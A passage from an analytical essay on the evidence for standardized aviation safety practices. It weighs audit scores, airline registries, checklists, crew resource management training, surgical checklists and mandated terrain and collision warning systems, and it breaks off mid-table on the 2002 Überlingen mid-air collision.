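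Both 737 MAX crashes are also included in the figures for the third group, which contains Indonesia and Ethiopia. The rounded figures imply roughly 900 passenger deaths in that group over the five years, more than a third of them on the two MAX aircraft. Without the two crashes, the third group's death rate would still have been more than twenty times the first group's. But in a table of countries, a flaw in an American design can look like a failure of the countries whose airlines bought the aircraft.

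Countries with worse safety records can catch up. According to MIT News' *Study: Commercial air travel is safer than ever*, Barnett's previous study found that safety improved sharply in China and eastern Europe from 2008 to 2017. It also found that flying in the most dangerous countries was about as risky as flying in the safest countries had been forty or fifty years earlier.

ICAO's audit scores measure more directly how fully a state applies the common rules. From 2022 to 2024, auditors worked from a list of 790 questions. Each applicable question counts equally, so an out-of-date regulation can lower a state's score as much as a missing inspection programme. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score for the questions it considers most urgent.

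According to ICAO's report on the audits, the average score of 159 states rose by 6.2 percentage points over ten years, from 62.47 per cent, and the figure for 2025 was 69 per cent. Scores rose most for writing laws and regulations, training inspectors and setting up authorities, by an average of 9.6 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for continuing surveillance and 2.0 for resolving known safety problems. Individual states' scores can also change a great deal from one audit to the next. They rose by an average of 21 points in 50 cases and fell by an average of 15 in 39, so either oversight changes quickly or the score is a rather noisy measure of it.

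ICAO reported in 2011 that audit scores correlate with accident rates, but did not say how strongly. The report also shows that states with more air traffic tend to have higher scores. These states are often richer and can afford better runways, radar and aircraft, so the correlation might exist even if audits and rules had no effect.

Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015), in *International standardization compliance in aviation*, took wealth into account. They used negative binomial regression, a method for counts such as deaths, which are zero in most years and very high in a few. They found that deaths were related to states' compliance with international standards, and that fatality rates also varied with gross domestic product and population. Spence (2013), in a master's thesis of the same title, had reported that fatality rates were lower where compliance was higher, and that this relationship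 was statistically significant regardless of a state's wealth or the size of its aviation industry.

This is the most direct evidence that following common rules is associated with safer flying, and it makes it less likely that national wealth is the whole explanation. But gross domestic product is a poor guide to mountains, weather or the age of aircraft. A competent government may also both comply with ICAO's standards and maintain its runways, so compliance may be partly a sign of competence.

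In *Flying safe* (2025), Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker reached a similar result with data on airlines from 70 countries between 1990 and 2016. They mainly studied company boards, but they also found that airlines had better safety records in countries with stricter regulation, stronger law enforcement and better air transport infrastructure. They controlled for the airlines' finances, so the result isn't simply because airlines in better-governed countries are richer.

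Accident reports alone can't show whether poor government oversight raises the risk of an accident. According to an older IATA figure quoted by Flight Safety Foundation, deficient oversight contributed to 33 per cent of accidents over five years. We would also need to know the share of safe flights that took place under equally poor oversight. If that was also 33 per cent, flights under poor oversight had accidents no more often than other flights.

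ICAO assesses its audit programme as a whole, which began in 1999, by comparing the actual number of fatal accidents with the number there would have been if the accident rate had stayed at its 1975–1999 low while traffic grew. ICAO credits the improvement to the audits together with other factors such as technology. This comparison overstates the effect of all of them, because the risk of dying was already halving every decade before the audits began. A fair comparison would assume that this decline continued. Barnett's series shows the same pace of decline in 1998–2007 and a faster one in 2008–2017. The faster decline could be a delayed effect of the audits or the result of many other things.

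### Airlines that pass a common audit

IATA audits airlines much as ICAO audits states. Airlines that pass the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) join a registry. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) gives a 2025 rate of 0.98 accidents per million flights for airlines on the registry and 2.55 for other airlines.

The difference is too large to be a coincidence. Registered airlines made about 3.7 times as many flights as unregistered airlines, so if accidents had been in proportion to flights, unregistered airlines would have had about 11 of the 51 accidents, but they had 21. Deaths follow a less consistent pattern because so few accidents cause them. Unregistered airlines had a fatality risk of 0.00 in 2024, when nearly all the deaths on board were at registered airlines, and 0.45 in 2025.

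The gap between registered and unregistered airlines may have more to do with their aircraft than with audits. Turboprops, whose engines drive propellers, had 4.08 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 1.03 for jets. Turboprops made less than half of unregistered airlines' flights, although IATA says these airlines fly mainly turboprops. IATA's rates imply about 3.7 million turboprop flights in 2025, and unregistered airlines made about 8.2 million flights in total. If unregistered airlines had made all the turboprop flights, and both groups had average accident rates for each kind of aircraft, the unregistered airlines would have had about 2.4 accidents per million flights and the registered ones about 1.0. The mix of aircraft could therefore in principle produce almost the whole gap.

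Aircraft type is unlikely to explain quite that much. All IATA members eligible for the audit are on the registry, and even among turboprops, members had 1.16 accidents per million flights in 2021–2025, compared with 3.70 for turboprops worldwide.

Some of that difference may come from where they fly. African airlines' turboprops averaged 14.40 accidents per million flights over the same five years, compared with 0.96 for Asia-Pacific airlines' turboprops. IATA found that airport facilities contributed to 16 per cent of all accidents in 2025, and that rigid obstacles near runways probably made some survivable accidents fatal. An airline that passes an audit may still have to use runways with such obstacles. Rates also vary widely from year to year in regions with few flights. The turboprop rate for the Commonwealth of Independent States, which includes Russia and several other former Soviet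 republics, rose from zero in 2024 to 64.86 in 2025 because of four accidents.

Finally, airlines choose whether to seek an audit. An airline with the money and managers to prepare for one would probably have been safer than average anyway.

### Money, and comparing an airline with itself

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether profitability affects accident rates, using data on 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose modeled accidents as rare random events, with the expected number equal to an airline's flights multiplied by its accident rate. In this model, the rate depends on average flight length, experience, the share of international flights, whether the airline is Alaskan, the year, and the airline's operating margin in the previous year. Rose used the previous year's margin because an accident can reduce profits in the year it happens.

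The coefficient on operating margin was −0.969, with a standard error of 0.537. A one-standard-deviation rise in the margin (7.6 percentage points) was associated with about 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. The result is weak evidence by itself because it is significant at the 10 per cent level but not at 5 per cent.

Rose compared each airline with its own average to remove permanent differences between airlines, such as having managers who are good at both making profits and preventing accidents. The estimated effect of profits on accidents became larger and more precise, which suggests that money itself matters. The effect appeared strongest among the smaller airlines, with no clear effect among the largest.

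These airlines all had the same national regulator, so common rules did not make them equally safe. Rose suggests that the FAA may have supervised the largest airlines more closely and left them less room to cut spending on safety. If so, strict enforcement of a common rule weakens the link between an airline's profits and its safety, but the study did not test this.

Other studies of airlines' finances and safety have had mixed results. Oster and colleagues review an earlier American study that found no significant relationship, and a Canadian one in which, among the smallest airlines, the most profitable were less safe. Small Canadian airlines that spent more on maintenance earned less and had fewer accidents. A difference in finances between registered and unregistered airlines could therefore distort the IOSA comparison, though the direction is not always obvious.

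The best way to evaluate IOSA would be to compare each airline's accident rate before and after it joined. A researcher would need the date each airline joined and its flights and accidents for several years on either side. Because accident rates were falling generally, the researcher would also need the same information for similar airlines that did not join at the time. The study should track airlines that later left the registry or went out of business. Airlines that sought an audit because of a crash would need special care, since their records would probably have improved anyway after an unusually bad year. IATA's update instead compares registered airlines with unregistered ones year by year.

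Even a well-designed study could easily miss a useful effect. Suppose 100 airlines join, each making 50,000 flights a year, and a researcher has data for the five years before and the five years after. At 2.55 accidents per million flights, the airlines would have about 64 accidents before joining. If the audit prevents one accident in five, they would have about 51 afterwards. A difference of 13 between two counts of that size often arises by chance.

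### Aircraft as an explanation

Oster and colleagues credit many changes for the improvement in safety. Engines and other components became more reliable. Pilots trained in better simulators, and a better understanding of human error changed training and regulations. Navigation, air traffic control and weather forecasting improved, and warning devices nearly eliminated one type of accident on the aircraft that carried them. Oster and colleagues give much of the credit to careful investigation of past accidents and analysis of what many accidents had in common. They do not estimate how much each change contributed.

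This list includes both shared practices and shared designs. A researcher testing whether checklists or audits work has to control for newer aircraft, but a study of standardization as a whole has to include their effects. A more reliable engine makes flying safer at every airline that buys it, and a hidden flaw in that engine would likewise affect them all. Some of the long decline in deaths is therefore evidence for shared designs, though people usually cite it in support of shared practices.

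Comparing accident rates across generations of aircraft would not isolate the effect of design. Richer airlines can replace their aircraft sooner, and they may have better-trained crews and fly between better-equipped airports. Older types may pass to airlines with less money, so their accident rates can reflect their later owners as much as their engineering. Rose notes that propeller aircraft tended to be riskier than jets, but also that airlines with the shortest routes relied on them more.

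Oster and colleagues found little variation in safety among the major airlines of the developed world in the decade before their review. Developing countries had much poorer records, but many of the airlines that had fatal accidents published no data on how many flights they made, so nobody could calculate reliable accident rates for them. Studies that need both accident and flight counts may therefore have to leave out some of the airlines that would be most informative about the effects of missing or weak common rules.

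### What an average hides about a new design

Both 737 MAX crashes happened in 2018–2022, the safest period in Barnett and Reig Torra's series. The average can stay low even when a new aircraft is dangerous, because a new type makes only a small share of the world's flights.

Someone watching only the worldwide accident rate could miss a dangerous new aircraft design. Suppose the design has three fatal accidents per million flights, about 27 times ICAO's worldwide average of 0.11 for 2025, and makes 500,000 of the world's 38 million flights in a year. It would add about 1.5 fatal accidents on average, raising the worldwide rate from 0.11 to about 0.15, still far below the 0.27 that ICAO recorded for 2024.

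The design's own record would not help much at first. At that accident rate, the chance of completing 500,000 flights without a fatal accident is about 22 per cent. If a type has made *n* flights with no fatal accidents, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident only that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. For 500,000 flights this limit is six per million, more than fifty times the average. To show that it was at least as safe as the average in 2025, the type would need some 27 million flights without a fatal accident, about 70 per cent of all the flights the world's scheduled airlines made that year. Airlines buy and fly new types long before then, so they must rely on the manufacturer's analysis and the regulator's review of it.

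## Studies of checklists and crew resource management

The worldwide accident rate reflects every change in aviation, so researchers have to study a practice directly to learn whether it works. They have watched crews use checklists in the cockpit and tested pilots before and after training in crew resource management (CRM). These studies are good evidence of how crews behave, but much weaker evidence of how many accidents either practice prevents.

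### How a checklist works and where it came from

Before each stage of a flight, such as starting the engines or taking off, the pilots go through a list of things to check. One pilot calls out an item, for example the flaps, which extend from the wing to give more lift at low speed. The other pilot checks their position, moves them if necessary, and responds with the setting. Degani and Wiener (1990), in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, a report for NASA, point out that the list jogs the pilots' memory, divides the work between them, and lets each catch the other's mistakes.

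A second pilot is a useful safeguard only if both pilots look at what is being checked. When airliners went from three crew members to two, several airlines allowed the pilot who was not flying to read out some checklist items and answer them alone. This removes much of the protection, because someone who has just set a switch wrongly may expect to see it set correctly. Several airline managers told Degani and Wiener that checklist work in two-pilot cockpits was below the standard they expected.

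Pilots usually trace the modern checklist to a crash at Wright Field, Ohio, on 30 October 1935. The US Army was evaluating Boeing's Model 299, a prototype four-engine bomber. The crew took off without releasing a lock that held the control surfaces still on the ground, and the aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed, killing two of the men on board. Army pilots responded by writing short lists of steps for each stage of flight, and the aircraft went into service as the B-17. Written reminders existed before the crash. Degani and Wiener mention US Air Service checklists from 1920 that told pilots not to trust any altitude instrument. They also found that a 1943 bomber checklist was very similar in concept and design to a 1990 airliner checklist.

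### How checklists fail

Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews at one US airline on 72 flights, without telling them what the study was about. They also interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines and read accident and incident reports. They had set out to study the checklist's printed format, such as type size and layout, but concluded that the main issues were how airlines designed the procedure and why some pilots misused or skipped it.

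American investigators had recently named misuse of a checklist as a probable cause of three accidents in fifteen months. In two of them, the crews of a Northwest MD-80 at Detroit and a Delta 727 at Dallas-Fort Worth tried to take off without extending the flaps. The alarm meant to warn of this mistake failed on both aircraft.

A paper card has no marker to show which item the crew has reached, so an interruption can make them lose their place. One pilot reported to NASA's confidential reporting system that he broke off a checklist to tell the flight attendants about the sale of their airline, then went on discussing it with the first officer and never finished the last item. He thought he must have read 9.9 thousand pounds on the fuel gauges when the flight required 19.0 thousand. The crew noticed the shortage during the flight, with about 4,000 pounds left.

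When checklists are long and repeated often, some pilots check only the items they think could kill them. One airline's list for the DC-9-50 had 81 items between engine start and takeoff, and pilots on short routes may have to go through their checklists as often as ten times a day. Managers lengthen the lists by adding an item after each mistake. On two occasions, a 757 landed with flight attendants still standing because the crew relied on an automatic sign as the signal to prepare the cabin. The airline's FAA inspector then required pilots to operate the sign by hand and added that step to the landing checklist. Degani and Wiener warn that such additions may solve the immediate problem but make pilots take the whole list less seriously.

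US rules required every airline to have a checklist and every crew to follow it, but left the design to the airline and its FAA inspector. As a result, one airline's 757 checklist had 50 items before takeoff and another's had 13. The shorter list left out items that the aircraft's computer would flag anyway. Supporters of the short list said that computers monitor more reliably than people, while critics pointed to the failed alarms at Detroit and Dallas. Degani and Wiener doubted that airlines could ever agree on which items were essential, or easily measure whether a short list worked better.

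The study's observations came from one airline, whose crews knew an observer was sitting behind them. The study explains how checklists fail, but it could not measure how many accidents they prevent.

### What CRM teaches and how it spread

On 28 December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel and crashed near Portland, Oregon, while its crew was dealing with a landing gear problem. Ten people died. Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm write in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* that investigators blamed the captain for not accepting input from junior crew members and the flight engineer for not being assertive enough.

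NASA held a workshop for airlines the next year. Its researchers had found that most of the human errors behind airline crashes were failures of communication, decision-making and leadership, and many of the airlines at the workshop committed to training crews in these skills. United started the first comprehensive American programme in 1981, borrowing heavily from a course for business managers. Some pilots called such courses "charm school". One popular exercise asked pilots to imagine being stranded on the moon and rank the supplies they would need.

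Later courses dealt more with flying. They teach captains to brief the crew and invite objections, junior pilots to state concerns plainly, and everyone to share out the work in an emergency. Many include a full simulator flight in which the crew can practise these skills. Helmreich and his co-authors came to describe CRM as three defences against error. Suppose a pilot is about to enter the wrong position into the navigation computer. A careful briefing may prevent the mistake, a colleague who checks the entry before it takes effect can catch it, and a crew that keeps monitoring the aircraft's position may still notice the error in time to avoid hitting a mountain.

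The FAA published guidance on CRM in 1989. A year later it began letting airlines design their own pilot training, provided they gave every crew CRM training and simulated flights. ICAO standards also require airlines to train crews in human performance, which brought the subject into national rules around the world. Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues (2026), in *Whither CRM?*, note that the law now requires CRM training for pilots and cabin crew.

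### Four levels of evidence

Most evaluations of CRM use a scheme that Donald Kirkpatrick developed for training in general. Its four levels, from lowest to highest, are reactions (whether trainees liked the course), learning (whether their knowledge or attitudes changed), behaviour (whether they act differently at work or in a simulator) and results for the organization (for an airline, fewer accidents). A good result at one level doesn't guarantee one at the next, since a pilot can enjoy a course without learning anything, or learn something and never use it.

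*Does crew resource management training work?* (Salas, Wilson and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 28 published accounts of CRM training in aviation, medicine, shipping, offshore oil and nuclear power. Trainees generally liked the training, but the results for learning and behaviour were mixed, and the reviewers could not tell whether CRM had made any organization safer.

*Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) was more encouraging. It combined the results of 16 studies in a meta-analysis to estimate an average effect. *A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) did the same for 20 studies of medical teams in acute care. Its effect size, *d*, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures the spread of scores. Researchers conventionally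 call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Level | 16 studies (2008) | 20 studies in acute care (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions (out of 5) | 4 | 4.25 |
| Learning: knowledge | Medium effect | Large effect (*d* = 1.05) |
| Learning: attitudes | Large effect | Small effect (*d* = 0.22) |
| Behaviour | Large effect | Large effect (*d* = 1.25) |
| Results | Not analysed | Insufficient evidence |

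If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 1.25 means that the average trained person does better than about 89 per cent of untrained people, and an effect of 0.22 means about 59 per cent. The average behavioural effect is large, but individual courses could still vary a great deal, which may be why the 2006 review called the results mixed. A meta-analysis also leaves out studies that do not report enough data to calculate an effect, and O'Connor and his co-authors complained that researchers often failed to report these data.

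Some of the best evidence on behaviour comes from observers who rate crews on ordinary flights. Pilots can put on a good performance in a simulator test because their jobs may depend on it, so Helmreich and colleagues prefer these "line audits", in which a poor rating has no consequences for the crew. *Crew Resource Management and its Applications in Medicine*, by Pizzi, Goldfarb and Nash, describes an earlier study by Helmreich's group of more than 2,000 ordinary flights and simulator sessions. Observers rated more crews above average and fewer below average after the crews had CRM training. The observers were looking for the behaviour that the training taught, so their ratings show that crews adopted CRM but do not directly show that they flew more safely.

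The benefits may also fade. Helmreich and colleagues surveyed pilots several years after their first course and found that their support for its ideas had declined despite refresher training. Every airline had a few pilots who rejected CRM altogether, and extra training did little to change their minds.

Evidence from other industries is thinner still. *How Did Crew Resource Management Take-Off Outside of the Cockpit?* (Havinga, de Boer and colleagues, 2017) reviewed CRM in shipping, nuclear power, oil and gas, and air traffic control. To count as evidence, a result had to come from a comparison over time or between groups, include basic statistics, and use a sound measure. Only six results, from three studies, met these criteria. Two were positive, one was mixed and three showed no effect. One of the positive results was better teamwork among nuclear operators in a simulator, but the trained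 group had more experience than the control group, and the raters had designed and taught the course. All six results were measured right after training.

### The search for an effect on accidents

In *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme* (2012), O'Connor, Jones and colleagues evaluated CRM training in US naval aviation on three of Kirkpatrick's four levels, leaving out behaviour. Respondents agreed that CRM was helping to improve performance and safety in about 83 per cent of 51,570 survey responses. But they agreed with the survey's other statements at an average rate of 85 per cent, so this is weak evidence of particular enthusiasm for CRM. Aviators answered 73 per cent of the questions on a short knowledge test correctly. Their attitudes mostly matched what the courses taught, except that they tended to believe an emergency would impair other people's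 performance but not their own.

The researchers counted 238 mishaps at the highest level of severity among fighters, similar tactical aircraft and helicopters from 1997 to 2007. Each had killed or permanently disabled someone, destroyed an aircraft or cost more than $1 million. Investigators had found at least one CRM failure in 69 per cent of them, compared with about 56 per cent in an earlier study of 1990–1996. The share could have risen without CRM failures becoming more common, if mechanical failures became rarer or investigators looked harder for poor teamwork.

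The researchers then tested whether the mishap rate had changed. They simulated 10,000 eleven-year records with a constant rate to see how much the yearly numbers would vary by chance. The actual numbers did not vary significantly more than the simulated ones, either for all mishaps or for those involving a CRM failure.

O'Connor and colleagues correctly concluded that there was no evidence of an effect on mishaps, but their test was very unlikely to detect one. The Navy had introduced CRM in the late 1980s, so its aviators were already receiving the training throughout the study period, 1997 to 2007. If CRM had prevented a third of mishaps in each of those years, the rate would still have been constant.

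The test would also have missed a fairly large improvement during those years. The tactical aircraft had about eight CRM-related mishaps a year, and chance alone gives such a count a standard deviation of about 2.8. If the rate had fallen steadily by 30 per cent over the eleven years, the expected standard deviation would have been about 3.0, which is almost impossible to tell apart from 2.8 with eleven yearly counts. A test for a downward trend would have been more likely to detect the decline, because it uses the order of the counts as well as their spread.

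One earlier naval study found that mishaps caused by aircrew error had fallen after CRM training, and another found no change. None of the Navy's own evaluations could compare trained squadrons with untrained ones over the long run, because every aviator has to take the training.

In *The Transformation of CRM-based Training and it Effects on Aviation Safety*, Rudari, Spence and colleagues from a Purdue University student chapter of the Flight Safety Foundation looked for an effect of CRM training on safety in US commercial aviation. They searched the stated causes of accidents and incidents in the national database for words associated with poor CRM, and calculated the yearly rate of matching events per million departures from the 1960s to 2013. They then used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend line to the data from before a policy begins and tests whether the line's level or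 slope changes afterwards.

The rate of CRM-related events was rising before the FAA's policy and kept rising after it, peaking at 10.1 per million departures in 1997 before falling. Rudari and colleagues took this as evidence that CRM had reduced accidents after a delay, because airlines at first complied with the policy without really applying it.

A delay is plausible, but there are other explanations. The researchers took their search words from modern CRM theory, and investigators in the 1960s would seldom have used them. Matches could have risen in the 1980s and 1990s just because investigators were learning the vocabulary. The later fall came when flying was becoming safer for many reasons. A better study would have tracked accidents unrelated to teamwork over the same years, to see whether they fell as much. The researchers also used a 10 per cent significance level rather than the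 more usual 5 per cent.

### Why accident rates can hardly settle the matter

Helmreich and colleagues argue that researchers will never be able to draw strong conclusions about CRM from accident rates, because accidents are too rare and courses differ too much to be treated as one programme. Incident reports are more common, but pilots choose whether to submit them, so a rise may only mean that pilots have become more willing to report.

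Making a practice universal also makes it harder to evaluate. The best time to measure CRM's effect was the 1980s, when some airlines had adopted it and others had not. Once regulators required it everywhere, researchers had no untrained group for comparison. O'Connor and colleagues thought it would now be unethical to create one by withholding the training. Researchers could still compare different kinds of course, or introduce a new course at airlines in random order.

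CRM's defenders reply that accident rates are the wrong measure. They argue that poor teamwork contributed to many past crashes and that trained crews work together better, so these crews are likely to have fewer accidents. Any single study can be disputed, but they think the results together point to a safety benefit.

This argument is reasonable, and the studies' failure to find an effect on accidents does little to weaken it, because they would probably have missed a real effect. But the argument depends on improved behaviour lasting and preventing accidents. Investigators often find poor communication after a crash, but they rarely know how often crews with equally poor communication land safely. Havinga and colleagues also question whether changing attitudes does much to change behaviour, since one study of mariners found no clear link between the two. CRM probably prevents some accidents,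 but nobody has a good estimate of how many.

Pizzi and colleagues say that the aviation industry accepted CRM on its "face validity", meaning that it looked like the right remedy for a known problem. An inexpensive practice with little risk of harm may not need stronger evidence than that. But once an airline has adopted the practice, it is under less pressure to find out whether it still works. Pollitt and colleagues found few recent evaluations, and report complaints that some airlines have reduced CRM to a "checkbox" exercise, taught through lectures or online modules that trainees complete alone. Such an airline meets the training requirement, but its crews get little practice in working together.

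### What happened when surgeons adopted a checklist

Surgery is a useful test of whether aviation's practices work elsewhere, because deaths and complications are common enough to measure. The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a surgical checklist partly inspired by aviation's. *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals* describes its 19 items, which staff check before anaesthesia, before the first incision and at the end of the operation. The WHO piloted the checklist in eight hospitals in rich, middle-income and poor countries. The pilot study, published in 2009, compared patients treated before and after the checklist's introduction and found that deaths and complications both fell.

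Ontario then required its hospitals to adopt surgical checklists. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues compared patients across the province before and after adoption and found no significant reduction in deaths or complications.

One possible reason is that Ontario's hospitals adopted the checklist without always using it properly. For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), Gagliardi, Straus, Urbach and colleagues interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists. They found that teams went through the checklist inconsistently and often recorded it as complete when it was not.

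Hospitals in Colorado and Switzerland had the same difficulty. Colorado hospitals reported that checklists were standard practice, but a statewide survey suggested otherwise. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, therefore had trained staff at ten hospitals observe 854 operations, and found that compliance fell short. Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach (2022), in *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland*, write that hospitals often don't use the list regularly or carefully enough, which probably limits how well it protects patients.

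An effective checklist can seem ineffective if teams often fail to use it properly. Suppose a checklist prevents a quarter of deaths when used properly, and teams do so in 40 per cent of operations. Deaths would then fall by only 10 per cent overall, which a study could easily miss. A regulator who assumed that every hospital with a checklist policy always used it properly would expect a fall of 25 per cent.

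But poor use may not fully explain the difference. The eight pilot hospitals had no comparison group, so other improvements may have contributed to their results. Taking part in a research project may also have made their staff more careful in general. Some of the hospitals were in poor countries, where more deaths may have been avoidable than in Ontario. The contrast between the two studies is good reason to doubt that a mandate will reproduce a pilot study's results, but it does not prove that the checklist would have worked in Ontario if everyone had used it.

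Operating-room staff may also have been less ready for the practice than airline crews. Pizzi and her co-authors describe a survey of more than 30,000 airline crew members and 1,033 operating-room staff. Ninety-four per cent of the airline crew and 55 per cent of senior surgeons rejected steep hierarchies, in which juniors do not question their seniors. Seventy per cent of these surgeons said they performed effectively in critical moments even when tired, compared with 26 per cent of pilots. A checklist is less likely to catch a surgeon's mistake if the nurse who notices it is afraid to speak.

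### Does everyone need the same version?

Nearly all these studies compare how crews or surgical teams perform with and without a practice. None tests whether an industry is safer when every organization uses the same version. CRM could be valuable even if every airline taught it differently, and to a large extent airlines do. Regulators generally list the topics a course must cover and leave the content to the airline.

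The available evidence suggests that courses work better when organizations adapt them. Helmreich and colleagues report that even within the United States, courses bought from other organizations had less effect than those airlines developed around their own operations. American courses did worse abroad, especially where junior pilots considered it disrespectful to question a captain. The US Navy prescribes seven skills but has 48 versions of its programme, one for each type of aircraft. In the early 2000s, its fighter and other tactical aviators were less enthusiastic about CRM than their colleagues, but they caught up after the Navy tailored the training to them. None of this evidence is experimental, and enthusiasm is only the lowest of Kirkpatrick's levels.

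The case for using the same procedures within one airline is stronger. Pilots who have never met can fly together because each knows what the other will do, and a pilot who changes aircraft has less to relearn. Degani and Wiener cite a Boeing survey of 20 airlines whose crews caused fewer accidents than average. Sixteen of these airlines used the same checklist philosophy and format for all their aircraft. The survey would be more informative if it had included airlines with worse records, because they may have been just as consistent.

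Even within one airline, imposing a common version can remove a safeguard. Degani and Wiener describe a merger in which the buyer replaced all the other airline's procedures with its own to standardize them. The acquired airline had a special checklist for taxiing on one engine, improved over 22 years, which made sure that crews extended the flaps. Under the buyer's procedures, crews could not finish the taxi checklist until both engines were running. A pilot from the acquired airline shut down an engine to save fuel in a long queue, then hurried onto the runway when his turn came. He realized that the flaps were still retracted only when an alarm sounded.

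Different versions also limit how far a mistake can spread. An error in common training can reach pilots everywhere, as happened with the way the industry once taught stall recovery. But an airline that writes its own course may write a bad one. Pollitt and colleagues say that many operators lack the time and expertise to design good training, and small airlines in particular might do better with a well-made common course.

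According to Havinga and colleagues, Salas and his co-authors wanted both crew resource management (CRM) training and its evaluation to be more standardized. Havinga and colleagues argue for less standardization, because the name "CRM" already covers such different courses that it hides what each is meant to change.

Airlines could measure results the same way while teaching different courses. European regulators developed the NOTECHS system for rating crews on skills such as cooperation and decision-making, and airlines may use or adapt it. If enough airlines rated their crews the same way, researchers could compare the courses and find out which worked best, but only if airlines were free to teach different ones.

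## Mandated warning equipment and shared incident data

A rule that makes airlines fit a warning device is easier to evaluate than a training course. The rule takes effect on a known date and the device targets one kind of accident, so researchers can check whether that kind became rarer afterwards while others did not. Incident reporting and joint safety programmes are harder to test because they target many kinds of accident at once.

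### Ground-proximity warning

Crews sometimes fly a working aircraft into a mountain, the sea or flat ground without realizing they are so close to it. Investigators call this controlled flight into terrain. The ground-proximity warning system (GPWS), developed in the 1970s, uses a radio altimeter to measure the aircraft's height above the ground directly below and sounds an alarm if the aircraft is approaching the ground too fast. According to Flight Safety Foundation, US airlines began fitting the device voluntarily, and the FAA made it compulsory in 1974.

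That December, a TWA airliner without the device hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, according to AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners. The FAA's response to the crash also included new rules for pilots and controllers on approach clearances, and an incident reporting system. Any improvement that followed in the United States therefore can't be credited to the device alone.

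Elsewhere the first device was a disappointment. From July 1979, ICAO required it on newly certificated aircraft that weighed over 15 tonnes or carried more than 30 passengers, but only recommended it for older ones. Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, later found that flying into the ground was still the largest single cause of accidents in its data, with more than 2,000 deaths.

One reason was that a radio altimeter measures only the distance to the ground below, so it gives little warning of a steep mountainside ahead. In December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a ridge near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. The plane carried the older device, which sounded only about twelve seconds before impact.

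An enhanced version arrived in 1996, according to the NBAA, an association of business aircraft operators. It compares the aircraft's satellite position with a stored map of terrain and obstacles, and can give the crew about 60 seconds' warning, as Uniting Aviation's *Aviation Safety* explains. Regulators call such equipment a terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS). The FAA issued a rule in March 2000 requiring it on new aircraft from March 2002 and on existing ones from March 2005. ICAO's deadline for larger turbine aircraft was January 2007.

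Before issuing the rule, the FAA commissioned two studies of past crashes, which found that the new system could have prevented 95 to 100 per cent of them. *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)*, an FAA report (Potter, 2006), stated that no US-registered aeroplane with the system had ever flown into terrain. This was only fourteen months after the final deadline, and American airlines seldom had such crashes anyway. But the FAA's accident investigators knew of no case elsewhere in the world either, and AeroSafety World (2009) still reported none among aircraft whose system was working.

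The perfect record did not last. In July 2010, an Airblue Airbus A321 flew into hills near Islamabad, killing 152 people, after its crew failed to act on repeated terrain warnings. In 2013, a UPS cargo aircraft equipped with the system hit the ground short of a runway in Birmingham, Alabama. The system has to allow low flight near runways, so it gives less protection there.

During the same years, satellite navigation also made crews less likely to get lost, and airlines trained pilots specifically to avoid flying into terrain. But better pilots and newer aircraft should reduce many kinds of accident, and the fall was especially steep for the kind that the equipment targeted. Potter notes that flying into terrain was the leading cause of death in commercial aviation when the industry's joint safety team first met in 1997, and that loss of control had since overtaken it. According to Oster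 and colleagues, warning devices have nearly eliminated terrain crashes among the aircraft that carry them.

Comparisons with unequipped aircraft are less reliable. *Did Technology Improve Safety?* finds that most crashes into terrain involved general aviation (mainly private and business flying), which the requirement did not fully cover. But private pilots often fly alone, at low altitude and in simpler aircraft, so they would probably hit terrain more often even with the same equipment.

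Terrain warning is a success for both shared equipment and a shared rule. It does create a new common-mode failure, because if a stored map omits a mountain, every aircraft using that map has the same error. But the map backs up the crew's own navigation, so an error in it causes a crash only if the crew is also lost.

### A system that keeps aircraft apart

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last defence against mid-air collisions. It receives signals from other aircraft's transponders, radio devices that report identity and altitude. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* explains that TCAS then calculates how close each aircraft will come and how soon. If the time is short, it announces the traffic. If the danger continues, it gives the crew a "resolution advisory", an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft carry TCAS, the units coordinate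 so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

The US Congress required the system after an Aeromexico airliner and a light aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, killing 82 people. It became compulsory for airliners in the United States in 1993 and in Europe and the Middle East in 2000.

Collisions between airliners were already so rare that accident counts before and after these dates can't give a precise estimate of the benefit. Controllers also acquired better radar and automatic alerts. Later collisions show the limits of the protection. In 2006 an airliner and a business jet collided over Brazil, killing 154 people, because the jet's transponder was not transmitting. In January 2025 a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67. They were about 300 feet up, and TCAS gives no instructions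 to climb or descend that close to the ground.

### Two crews with different rules

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on paths that crossed at right angles. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. His colleague had gone to rest, a long-standing practice that managers tolerated, which left the controller working at two screens on two radio frequencies. Technicians had put his radar into a reduced mode without a visual conflict alert and had switched off the main telephones. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to call him eleven times.

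BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau, reconstructs the last minute.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic | TCAS announces traffic |
| 43 | Controller tells the crew to descend | |
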